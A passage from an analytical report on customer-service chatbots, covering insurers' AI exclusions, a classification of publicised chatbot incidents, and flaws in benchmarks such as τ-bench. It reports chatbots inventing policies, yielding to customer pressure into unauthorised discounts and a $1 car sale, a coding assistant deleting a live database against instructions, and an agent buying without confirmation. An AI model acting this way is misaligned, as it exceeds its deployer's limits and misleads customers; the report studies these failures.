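New York's proposal would produce some useful data even without an experiment. According to Brinsa, companies would have to count, at least once a year, the automated interactions they resolved without a transfer and those in which the customer returned within three days of an earlier attempt. If many customers returned, that would suggest the automated systems were failing, although the count would miss anyone who gave up and never tried again.

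If experience is the main cause, customers' habits will change more slowly than the technology. Someone who spent years struggling with phone menus has good reason to ask for a person immediately, even if the company has just installed a much better system. A firm that tried the new system for a few weeks might see most customers avoid it and conclude that they will never accept AI, even though few had used it long enough to learn that it worked.

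## What insurers' exclusions say about the risk

A firm that keeps its chatbot away from customers may have misjudged the chatbot or the customers. Insurers should be better judges, since their business is estimating what other companies' mistakes will cost. During 2026, many American insurers obtained permission to exclude AI from their policies. Whether this means they examined language models and found them too dangerous depends on what the policies covered before and why the insurers want to exclude AI.

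### What a deployer's policies pay for

A deployer may hold four main kinds of insurance:

- Commercial general liability pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. It also covers "personal and advertising injury", which according to the law firm Lathrop GPM includes defamation and invasion of privacy.
- Errors and omissions insurance, or professional indemnity, pays when a careless mistake in a firm's services costs a client money.
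- Cyber insurance pays for data breaches, break-ins to computer systems and some kinds of fraud.
- Directors' and officers' insurance pays for claims about how people ran the company, for example by shareholders who think it exaggerated what its AI could do.

Many of these policies don't mention AI, so whether they pay for a model's mistake depends on the kind of harm it causes. The industry calls this "silent AI". In its buyers' guide, *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, the large insurer Chubb expects most AI losses to lead to familiar kinds of claims. If an AI system gives a customer wrong instructions and the customer loses money, Chubb expects errors and omissions insurance to cover the claim and general liability to do so only rarely. If a chatbot defames someone, Chubb expects the claim to fall first under media liability, a specialist policy for published content, and sometimes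 under general liability.

A firm that deploys a language model can seldom pass such losses back to the developer. OpenAI's standard terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Developers protect customers against some intellectual-property claims, but a shop whose chatbot misleads people about refunds will have to cover the loss another way.

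### The three standard exclusions

Most American general liability policies build on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 three optional exclusions took effect, which an insurer can attach to a policy. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from a trade association of insurance agents, describes what each removes:

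- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate form of cover for products and completed work.

In each case the harm must arise out of "generative artificial intelligence". CG 40 48, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines this as any machine-learning system that learned from data and can produce text, images, code or other content. That includes any language model, but probably not a purely scripted chatbot, which isn't trained on data.

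The definition applies regardless of who sees the output first. If a shop assistant drafts an email with a language model, checks it and sends it, a claim over that email could arise out of generative AI, just as a claim over an unsupervised chatbot could. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. So these forms give a firm no reason to prefer internal use to customer-facing use, except that a customer-facing mistake may be more likely to lead to a claim.

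### How many insurers use them

*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that W. R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026. The headline's claim about thousands of policies is less well supported, because it rests on a count of filings. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level filing records up to 31 July, 2,369 of them in force. Insurers file separately in each state and often for several types of policy, so 60 insurers that each filed one form in 49 states would create 2,940 records, even if no policy included the form.

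Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big "I", calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may keep for its riskiest clients or never use. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management that he didn't yet know how many insurers were adopting them. *What construction companies should know*, from the broker Gallagher, reports that CG 40 47 has begun to appear on policies but gives no number.

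Regulators have mostly accepted insurers' requests to exclude AI. CSIS cites reporting by The Information that state commissioners approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests. Analysts at Insuraviews, a firm that tracks filings, put approvals at only about 41% in early 2026 and rejections at less than 1%, so many of the other filings were probably still pending. They also found that seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the filings, which suggests that a few large companies are driving the trend.

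### Broader exclusions

Some insurers have written wider exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion removes cover under directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. Its definition of AI includes systems that produce predictions or decisions as well as generative AI. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the wording, which specifically includes "promises, or agreements actually or allegedly made by a chatbot". The lawyer Hopkins (2026) presented the same clause in *AI and Policy Wordings* to a forum of the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, so interest in it extends beyond one American company.

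Nobody knows how courts will apply such language. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* says that courts traditionally read exclusions narrowly and in favour of the policyholder. Some of the wording is also open to dispute. Reuters' *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* (2025) found that one small insurer, Frederick Mutual, had defined AI in terms of itself.

### A false promise and a false accusation

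If the kettle shop's chatbot wrongly promises an £80 refund, the loss is purely financial. Nobody is hurt, nothing is damaged and nobody's reputation suffers, so the shop's general liability policy would normally pay nothing even without the AI exclusion, CG 40 47. Air Canada's mistake about bereavement fares caused the same kind of loss.

Errors and omissions insurance is the most likely source of cover, but a shop that sells kettles may never have bought any. If it has, the insurer could dispute whether answering a question about returns is a professional service. A court ruling that the chatbot's promise binds the shop could also create a problem, because the refund would then look like an ordinary contractual debt. Armilla AI's *AI Insurance* notes that technology firms' errors and omissions policies commonly exclude liability taken on by contract, including many guarantees about an AI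 system's performance, and an insurer might treat the refund similarly. Berkley's clause would rule out cover for the shop.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a rival's cheaper kettle, and the chatbot falsely replies that the rival has been convicted of selling counterfeits. The rival sues for defamation, much as the Munich publishers went to court over Google's search summaries. The shop's general liability policy may well cover the claim, but an ISO exclusion can remove that cover.

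| Policy | False refund promise | False accusation |
|---|---|---|
| General liability, no AI exclusion | Usually not covered | May be covered |
| General liability with CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 | Usually not covered | Not covered |
| Errors and omissions | May be covered | Covered if the policy includes media liability |
| Errors and omissions with Berkley's exclusion | Not covered | Not covered |

CG 35 08 doesn't appear in the table because it concerns only injury and damage. It or CG 40 47 would matter if a customer's kitchen caught fire after the chatbot told her the kettle was safe to run empty. General liability insurance exists for accidents like this, which could cost a shop far more than its refunds.

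Errors and omissions insurance matters most for ordinary customer-service mistakes. A firm afraid of repeating Air Canada's mistake loses little when its insurer attaches CG 40 47, but would have much more reason to worry about an exclusion like Berkley's.

### Insurance for AI errors

Some insurers sell cover for AI instead of excluding it. The best-documented example is Armilla AI, a Toronto company that writes policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Armilla's liability policy, launched with the insurer Chaucer in April 2025, covers false outputs and model drift, a gradual decline in performance. The policy now also covers mistakes by AI agents, including failure to pass a case to a person. Armilla AI's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* lists limits of up to $25 million per client and $5 million per model.

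One of Armilla's illustrations is nearly the same as the kettle case. A retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that the retailer doesn't offer, and customers bring a class action. The insurance pays the settlement and agreed legal costs, above a deductible (the part of a loss the client pays) and up to a limit. Ignoring the deductible and legal costs, a $5 million limit would cover more than 8,000 false promises as expensive as Air Canada's, which cost C$812, or roughly US$600. A chatbot that made 20 a day would take over a year to reach that limit. A single £80 refund would almost certainly fall below the deductible, so this insurance is useful mainly against repeated mistakes.

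Armilla examines each system before insuring it. Armilla AI's *Assess Risk* describes checks for bias and reliability, along with red-teaming, in which testers imitate attacks to find weaknesses. In *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*, Thaler (2025) reports chief executive Karthik Ramakrishnan's claim that these tests let the company estimate how likely a model is to fail, even without years of past claims. Car insurers, by contrast, rely heavily on records of past accidents. If Armilla's estimates are good, an insurer can set a price for covering a chatbot without waiting for a similar record to build up.

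Cover under an earlier product depended on how closely real use matched the tests. Armilla AI's *AI Warranty Term Sheet v3* (2024) let a firm that bought a model claim up to one year's cost if the model failed to meet the performance and fairness measures in Armilla's assessment. The term sheet excluded use with data that were missing, inaccurate or misleading compared with the data Armilla had tested. This protects the insurer if a client tests a chatbot on tidy questions and then exposes it to messy ones, but it may also exclude ordinary use, because customers ask messy questions.

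The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with a published standard and independent audits. According to Fortune (2025), its auditors try to make agents invent facts, leak data or act dangerously, and companies with safer systems pay less for insurance. Testudo, another specialist, planned to insure firms that use other companies' models, including in customer-service chatbots, without requiring what Big "I" calls invasive, time-consuming audits.

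Even a conventional insurer can ask about supervision. Hopkins suggests first asking applicants who will check the AI's output and what qualifications those people have. The suggested questions also cover staff training and, where outsiders use the system, legal disclaimers. The difference between a draft and a direct answer matters for these questions, although the ISO definition doesn't distinguish between them.

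These policies are still a small part of the market. CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per client, which would be ample for most shops but not for a large bank whose chatbot misled millions of account holders.

### The reasons insurers give

An insurer might exclude AI because it expects large losses, because it has too little data to set a price, or because a fault in one model could hit many policyholders at once. Only the first reason would directly suggest that language models are too unreliable to use with customers. Even then, insurers don't usually refuse a risk just because losses are high. They insure 18-year-old drivers, who crash often, but charge them more.

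AIG comes closest to predicting large losses. CSIS reports that in its filing the company called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" and expected claims to increase over time. American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to figures compiled by Testudo. But Testudo sells insurance against such cases, the count started from a low base, and the two largest categories it reports are patent and copyright claims. Disputes over what developers used to train their models are very weak evidence of how often a shop's chatbot will misquote the returns policy.

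Insurers and their advisers complain more often about missing information. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes a risk that can grow quickly and has "little loss history to model". Lockton Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, found that general liability insurers don't model or price AI risks. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025, it concluded that most answers reflected opinion rather than data, since insurers often don't know whether a client uses AI. An insurer that therefore charges everyone the same price ends up with a riskier group than it priced for, because firms with careless chatbots have the most reason to buy.

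Chubb's guide emphasises the size of losses, their correlation and the uncertainty around them more than the likelihood of an incident. Chubb is partly concerned about a mistake that one firm's system repeats across thousands of transactions. A fault in a model that thousands of its clients share is a harder problem for an insurer. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers couldn't afford an AI provider's mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

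Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of a chatbot error that costs $50,000. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about 100 claims a year, or $5 million, and the number of claims will almost always be between 70 and 130. A premium of $700 per shop, or $7 million in total, covers nearly any year. Now suppose all the shops use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that it fails for all of them together. The average cost is still $5 million a year, but in most years no shop makes a claim, and in about one year in 100 all 10,000 do. Those claims total $500 million, which is about 71 years of premiums.

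In both cases, a manager deciding whether to use the chatbot faces a 1% chance that her shop will lose $50,000, but only the second case could bankrupt her insurer. An insurer that fears the second case might therefore exclude chatbot losses even if the model is quite safe for any one firm.

Customer-service errors probably fall somewhere between these extremes. An outdated policy page affects one shop, while an update that makes a popular model too eager to please could affect thousands. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction. It compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and assesses selected threats against six conditions for insurability, such as whether losses are independent and have an upper bound. In its assessment, invented answers met all six conditions, but the failure of a widely shared model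 did not. None of the products examined covered the combined losses from such a failure across many policyholders.

Their study also shows that exclusion by one insurer doesn't make a risk uninsurable. Eight of the products were described as covering invented answers, and Leung and colleagues describe exclusion as a choice about which policies should carry a risk. Their evidence comes mostly from public materials, including marketing, so a policy might cover less in practice than its product page suggests.

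CSIS is more pessimistic. It cites an assessment by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, in which generative AI failed three of nine tests of insurability, including the one on information. The association also reproduced a grid of 14 AI risks and eight standard types of insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations were excluded. That number is high partly because each type of policy covers only a few kinds of loss to begin with. Most standard policies, for example, wouldn't pay for patent infringement even if a human had committed it.

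About twenty years ago, insurers discovered that ordinary policies might cover hacking, so they added exclusions and sold separate cyber insurance. Lyons sees the same pattern with AI, only faster. An exclusion can prepare the way for a new product, and insurers have a commercial reason to stop giving away cover they could sell. United Policyholders' *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* likewise argues that insurers tend to start with broad exclusions and adjust them later. United Policyholders gives PFAS, the long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick pans, as one example, but Big "I" reports that insurers are still moving towards absolute exclusions for those, so the adjustment isn't always quick.

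### What claims and prices would show

Claims data could distinguish between these explanations. The most useful figures would be the number and cost of claims per 1,000 insured chatbots per year, reported separately for customer-facing and internal systems. If expensive claims were much more common for customer-facing chatbots than for internal tools with similar workloads, the data would support the caution firms already show. If claims were rare and small, the exclusions would look more like a response to insurers' ignorance of the risk.

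The dates of claims would also help. If unrelated firms using the same model filed claims for failures in the same week, that would support the fear of a shared fault, while claims scattered through the year would suggest that most errors come from each firm's own documents and settings. A few years without a shared failure wouldn't rule out a later one, though, just as the insurer in the example could collect premiums for decades before its $500 million loss.

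Premiums would show how risky insurers think chatbots are before the claims arrive. If specialists quoted very different premiums for the same chatbot, and the quotes converged as claims accumulated, a lack of data probably led to the exclusions. If well-informed insurers consistently quoted high premiums, that would suggest they expect high losses. If insurers feared a fault that affected many clients at once, they might charge each client little but limit how many clients of the same developer they cover.

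Armilla publishes its coverage limits and the errors it insures against, but not its premiums or claims record. It would be especially informative to compare the price of insuring the same model with and without an employee who approves each answer. Insurers already ask applicants who checks the output, so they may soon be able to make this comparison.

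## Whether the known incidents are failures of alignment

Few firms or insurers publish figures on chatbot failures, so managers mostly learn about them from the news. The same few incidents appear in many articles, usually as evidence that language models invent things or can't be controlled. Some do support that conclusion, but others probably came from old scripts rather than language models.

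Three questions help to tell them apart:

- Was the system a language model?
- Did it have the correct information and instructions?
- Would a better-informed model with the same dispositions have failed too?

If more information would have prevented a mistake, it was a capability failure or a deployment error. If the model would have made the mistake anyway because of a disposition, such as a tendency to please people by agreeing with them, it was an alignment failure. Outsiders can seldom be certain which kind of failure occurred, because firms rarely publish their chatbots' instructions or source documents.

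### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot on 11 November 2022, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Language models already existed, but an airline would have been very early to offer one to passengers. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which held the airline liable for the chatbot's answer, noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of the chatbot.

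A spokesperson later told reporters that the airline had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, concludes that observers were wrong to take the chatbot for an AI system. *A Word of Caution*, from the law firm McMillan, is more tentative, but suggests that the chatbot may have matched keywords to prewritten answers, one of which was inaccurate or out of date.

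The answer's wording fits that explanation. It included a 90-day deadline, the name of a refund form and a link to the airline's page on bereavement travel. A language model could have written it, but it also reads like something an employee wrote for an earlier version of the policy.

On the other side, Air Canada's chief information officer had called the chatbot an AI "experiment", according to an Ars Technica article reproduced on downes.ca. But companies also used "AI" for programs that use machine learning only to identify a question's topic and then send a prewritten reply, so both descriptions may be accurate.

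Many later accounts leave out this uncertainty. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) discusses the case under a heading about AI hallucinations, the usual name for a language model's false statements. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists the case as *Air Canada Chatbot Reportedly Provides Inaccurate Bereavement Fare Information* and includes a press article that attributes the mistake to a language model's hallucination. Nothing in the tribunal's decision supports that explanation. If the answer came from an outdated script, the mistake was a deployment error, and a well-behaved language model that searched the same text would also have misinformed Moffatt. The case remains important for liability, but it is very weak evidence about how language models behave.

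### Old scripts in newer products

Virgin Money, a British bank, had a similar problem in January 2025. *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word 'virgin'* (Hogg, 2025) reports that a customer asked the bank's chatbot about merging two Virgin Money savings accounts, and the chatbot told him not to use words like that. It had apparently mistaken the bank's name for an insult. A person familiar with the matter told Hogg that the chatbot was an older one with basic language processing. Redi, the bank's newer assistant, did not make the same mistake when given the question. The bank removed the old chatbot but said the cause was more complicated than a single banned word.

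The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths uses a language model for its assistant, Olive, but the behaviour that made Olive famous probably didn't come from the model. *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (University of Sydney, 2026), by Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, describes how Olive began telling shoppers about its mother. Woolworths' comments suggest that employees had written these remarks years earlier, as "fun facts" to send when a customer typed something that looked like a date of birth. The company has since deleted the remarks.

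Olive also gave wrong prices for basic items. Gal attributes this to a different fault, a weak connection between the model and live price data. Better information would have prevented both problems. But a customer sees only one chat window and can't tell which sentences came from the model and which from a script that someone forgot to remove.

### Wrong answers about the law

New York City's business chatbot was a language model, and its mistakes could have done more harm. The city launched it in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that when journalists from The Markup and another newsroom, THE CITY, tested the chatbot in 2024, it said that businesses could take a cut of their workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal. It also suggested that landlords could discriminate against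 tenants with housing vouchers.

The correct information was available for at least one of these answers. Quartz pointed out that the city's website says discrimination against tenants on rental assistance has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. Nobody has published the text the chatbot retrieved. The search component may have missed the page, or the model may have misread it.

All three answers allowed the business owner to do something profitable. Perhaps the model tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, which would make the mistakes look more like alignment failures. But the reporters were looking for advice to break the law, and only a wrongly permissive answer fits that description. If the chatbot had wrongly told a café owner she needed a permit, the mistake would also have cost her money, but it wouldn't have been what the reporters were looking for. To separate the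 explanations, someone could have asked the chatbot the same questions as a landlord and then as a tenant, and checked whether its account of the law changed.

Later tests suggest that the chatbot's search was faulty. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot first told auditors it had no information on how a business should dispose of its rubbish, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It helped with a question about summer camps only after they changed the word order, and typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change its response. A wish to please the user wouldn't explain why capital letters matter. City officials told the auditors that generative AI may not always be consistent.

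After the first reports, the city added disclaimers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. This may have reduced false answers, but the chatbot then failed to answer many questions it should have. In a sample of 48 such questions from the summer of 2025, it left 23 about government services and programs unanswered, including one about who the mayor was. The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

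Other cases also involve missing or confused information. Internet Retailing reports that the chatbot of Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, gave a customer six steps for replacing the plug on an extension cord. In Queensland, where the customer lived, only a licensed electrician may do this work. The chatbot may have lacked the customer's location or the state's rule. The German chatbot that gave Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick false specialist titles may have confused them with colleagues on the same website. In both cases, a model with the same dispositions but better information would probably have answered correctly.

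### Invented policy

In April 2025, Cursor, an AI coding assistant, was logging customers out when they switched between devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that people who contacted support received an email from "Sam" saying this was expected under a new login policy. Sam was an AI bot, and the company had no such policy. According to eWeek, the email described a limit of one device per subscription as a "core security feature". A cofounder, Michael Truell, apologised on Reddit and wrote that the company was investigating a bug. By then some users had reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

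If Cursor's engineers were still looking for the cause, no internal document could have contained the right explanation. The bot's only correct response would have been to reply that the cause was unknown and pass the complaint to a person.

People disagree about what kind of failure this is. Some think the bot lacked information. PYMNTS calls such errors confabulations, in which a system without the answer produces a plausible one. On this view, the firm should give the bot better documents and send questions the documents don't cover to its staff. Others think the bot failed because it didn't disclose that it lacked the answer. They argue that missing information alone doesn't produce a false policy, since a new employee who knew nothing about the logouts would probably have asked a colleague.

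An invented answer is an alignment failure if the model could detect that it lacked the information, because it could then have given the answer its deployer obviously wanted. It is a capability failure if the model couldn't distinguish a guess from a known fact. In Roig's tests, all the models lacked the same facts, but some invented answers far more often than others. Missing knowledge therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the better models may have been more capable of noticing that the documents didn't contain the answer.

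Training could also teach a model to guess even when it can tell that it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a developer gives a model one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or saying "I don't know." Guessing then raises the model's average score even if it has only a 10% chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead loses four points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − 4(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only when p is above 80%, so below that the model scores better by saying "I don't know." A shop would want the second scheme, or a stricter one, because a false promise usually costs it much more than passing a question to an employee.

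A developer could test a bot by asking it some questions that its documents answer and some that they don't, and recording its confidence in each reply. If its confidence fell sharply when it invented answers, it had some sign that it lacked the answer but replied anyway. Cursor has not published such a test, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its bot did this. A better-informed bot would have got the login question right, but if it were just as likely to guess, it would have invented something else the next time its documents lacked an answer.

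### Chatbots that gave way

The cases most like alignment failures are those in which a customer talked a chatbot into something its deployer plainly didn't want. In December 2023, users discovered that the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, would do tasks unrelated to selling Chevrolets. The Autopian describes screen captures in which it wrote code for a fluid dynamics problem and appeared to recommend a Ford truck. Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* reports that one user got it to accept $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe SUV and to call this a legally binding offer. The offer was not binding, and Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot to the dealer, shut the chatbot down.

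It's hard to blame this on missing information. Any language model able to hold such a conversation has learned in training that a new car costs more than a dollar. A live price list would have given it a more exact figure, but probably wouldn't have stopped it from agreeing. Nobody outside Fullpath and the dealer knows whether its instructions ruled out agreeing to a sale.

The parcel company DPD had a similar embarrassment a month later. *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that DPD's chatbot failed to put Ashley Beauchamp, a musician with a missing parcel, through to a person. He began asking it for other things instead. It wrote a poem about its uselessness, called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world, and swore after saying that it wasn't allowed to.

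If DPD had instructed its chatbot not to swear, the chatbot could repeat that rule but still broke it when a customer asked, which would be an alignment failure by this report's definition. But a model's description of its own rules is weak evidence, because a model can invent rules as easily as it invents policies. DPD blamed an error after a system update and disabled the AI part of its chatbot. If the update had removed the instructions, the swearing was at least partly a deployment error.

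The evidence is even weaker for the British shop whose chatbot reportedly gave an 80% discount. Hinojosa notes that the story comes from an anonymous Reddit post of 6 February 2026 by someone who claimed to own the business. dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant* reports follow-up comments in which the owner said the chatbot was there to answer questions between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m. and had worked well for more than six months. Then a customer talked to it for an hour, and the chatbot made up a code for 25% off and eventually raised the discount to 80%. The checkout rejected the code, so the customer put it in the comments on an order worth thousands of pounds and paid a deposit. The owner cancelled the order and returned the money.

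The owner wrote that a chatbot shouldn't make financial decisions, but didn't say whether anyone had instructed this one not to. If nobody had, a one-line instruction might have prevented the discount. But the chatbot reportedly raised the discount from 25% to 80% during the conversation, without receiving any information that made the larger discount more reasonable. That looks much more like yielding to pressure than a lack of information.

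Models are vulnerable to this partly because the deployer's instructions and the customer's messages reach the model as parts of one text, and the model has to rely on its training to determine whose words take priority. A weak model might give in because it can't keep track of whose words those are, which would be a failure of capability rather than alignment.

Even a small weakness in a model matters when a customer keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a customer who makes 60 attempts in an hour has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. Real customers may do better, because they can learn from each refusal.

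### The incidents by cause

The table sorts the incidents by their most likely cause. When a chatbot gave in and also promised something it had no power to grant, the table lists the incident under exceeding authority.

| Main cause | Incident | Language model? | Would better information have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty source material or script | Air Canada, bereavement fares | Probably not | Yes |
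| Faulty source material or script | Virgin Money, rebuke to a customer | Reportedly not | Yes, with a better word filter |
| Faulty source material or script | Woolworths, remarks about a mother | Product yes, remarks apparently not | Yes, by removing the script |
| Faulty source material or script | Woolworths, wrong prices | Probably | Yes |
| Faulty source material or script | Bunnings, electrical advice | Probably | Probably |
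| Invented policy or fact | New York City, business rules | Yes | Probably |
| Invented policy or fact | Aesthetify, specialist titles | Probably | Probably |
| Invented policy or fact | Cursor, login policy | Yes | Only until the next gap |
| Yielding to the customer | DPD, poem and swearing | Yes | Probably not, unless its instructions were missing |
| Exceeding authority | Chevrolet dealer, $1 car | Yes | Probably not |
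| Exceeding authority | British shop, 80% discount | Apparently | Perhaps, if nobody had forbidden discounts |

Only the incidents at DPD, the Chevrolet dealer and the British shop are strong candidates for alignment failures. The Cursor incident is a fourth if its bot could detect that it was guessing. Some of these judgments could change if the firms published their logs. For example, if New York's chatbot had retrieved the right page on rental assistance and then told landlords the opposite, its classification in the table would be much less certain.

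### What incident collections leave out

These incidents don't show that about a third of chatbot failures are alignment failures, because they are the ones that reporters found interesting. *AI Gone Wrong* (Mousicos, 2023) contains a running list of AI errors that "made the news". According to the AI Incident Database, a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, also gathers its incidents automatically from news sources. Collections like these can show what goes wrong, but not how often, because they don't count the conversations that went well.

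The Chevrolet case is unusual because someone counted the attempts to trick the chatbot. The Autopian's headline put them at more than 3,000 in one weekend. According to Gizmodo Australia, Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, told reporters that people had been "at it for hours" and that the chatbot had resisted many attempts. He has an obvious interest in defending his product, but his claim is compatible with the screenshots. A chatbot that resisted 99.9% of 3,000 attempts would still have failed about three times, and one failure is enough for a viral post. The success rate of people trying to trick a chatbot also wouldn't reveal much about its conversations with people who want to buy a car.

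Even a firm with complete logs can disagree with its auditors about the failure rate. In July and August 2025, people asked New York's chatbot more than 2,200 questions and rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The Comptroller's auditors reported that 71% of those who gave feedback were dissatisfied. The city preferred to divide the negative ratings by all the questions, which gives about 2%. The 71% leaves out everyone who gave no feedback, and the 2% is accurate only if all of them were satisfied.

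The city also claimed accuracy above 95%. The auditors recalculated this using every question asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August. If July was similar, about 160 to 335 of the 2,200 questions did not get an answer that the city counted as accurate. That is several times the number of complaints, and probably few of those answers reached a newspaper.

The databases also miss disputes that firms settle quietly. The lawyer Barry Sookman told National Magazine that nobody knows whether Air Canada tried to settle with Moffatt. The law firm McMillan advises companies in similar disputes to strongly consider settling out of court, since Moffatt's claim for $812 made international news. Firms that follow this advice will keep their mistakes out of the databases, which may make their chatbots look more reliable than they are.

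The failures that nobody notices are probably a larger group. Customers may believe a wrong refusal, and one who talks a chatbot into a refund she isn't owed has good reason to keep quiet. People who trick a chatbot for fun, however, publish the result. The collections therefore contain plenty of cases where a chatbot gave in harmlessly, such as DPD's poem, but may contain very few where giving in cost the firm money.

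### Software faults, or alignment at low stakes

Managers can reasonably conclude that most of these cases were ordinary software faults. The remedies were to delete a script, connect a price database, correct a page or test obvious questions before launch, none of which requires progress in alignment research. Ordinary software also limited the damage when chatbots did give in to customers. The British shop's checkout rejected the invented code, and nobody got a Tahoe for $1. A firm that called its outdated returns page an alignment problem might wait for a better model instead of correcting the page.

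Yielding to the person in the conversation is a real alignment problem, and it is easy to observe in customer service. The firm and the customer want different things, and the model favors the customer, who is the one talking to it, even though it can often infer what each of them wants. More knowledge won't necessarily help, because a more capable model may resist crude tricks better but may also be better at predicting what a customer would like to hear. The tendency also appears outside badly configured chatbots. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that was too eager to please, and Anthropic's Claude gave away discounts when it ran a small shop.

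An opponent of this view could object that the Chevrolet chatbot was aligned with its user, who wanted an absurd promise and got one. The Codex paper defined misalignment by what the user would prefer. The chatbot met that standard and failed only under a definition that puts the deployer first, as this report's does.

If alignment means doing what the deployer wants, a chatbot that wrongly refused refunds because its shop liked to save money would count as aligned, though its customers would disagree. In a milder case, the dealer certainly didn't want its chatbot to recommend a Ford, but that may have been good advice for someone who needed a truck. A more reasonable standard would require the model to stay within the deployer's limits without deceiving customers about the facts. The $1 sale fails this standard because the offer was both unauthorised and false, while an honest opinion about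 a Ford might pass, depending on the dealer's instructions.

The stakes are low mainly because a shop's chatbot can do only a few harmful things, and the shop can put a software limit on each of them. A limit on refunds works because a refund is easy to identify. It would be much harder to write limits for an agent that negotiates with suppliers or manages a client's investments, because many of its harmful actions would look like ordinary ones. The firm would then depend much more on whether the model could resist pressure to give way.

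## Whether laboratory evaluations miss these failures

Laboratory evaluations, which test a model on prepared tasks apart from real use, are meant to show a firm before launch whether its model gives way under pressure, invents policies or breaks rules, but their record is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues list three systems that looked capable in internal assessments and then failed in use: New York City's business chatbot; Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it; and OpenAI's Operator, which bought something without asking the user to confirm.

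A test can miss a failure because its answer key is wrong, its customers are unlike real ones, it scores results but not conduct, or it measures something else. It's also possible that nobody ran a test.

### Wrong answer keys

τ-bench grades every conversation against an answer key, and the people who wrote the keys made a lot of mistakes. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, a study from Amazon, audited the tasks and found errors in 24 of the 50 for the airline.

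In one airline task, the answer key requires the agent to send a passenger a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows this only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking, and the passenger wants neither, so the agent should send nothing. An agent can pass only by breaking this policy. In a retail task, the answer key requires exchanging a product for an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids. Other tasks are ambiguous, such as when a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has several on file.

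These errors have a large effect on scores. The top score on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for all 50 airline tasks was 59%, while the top score on its page for the 26 sound tasks was 83%. If the same agent achieved both, it passed only about a third of the faulty tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that the errors also made agents look overconfident, because an agent that was sure of a correct answer lost marks when the key was wrong. But removing the faulty tasks didn't reliably improve consistency, so bad answer keys don't explain why agents succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

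The faulty tasks usually made agents look worse than they were. The certificate case is more worrying because it rewards the kind of generosity that firms fear. A developer who chose between two agents by their scores on such tasks would pick the one that gives money away.

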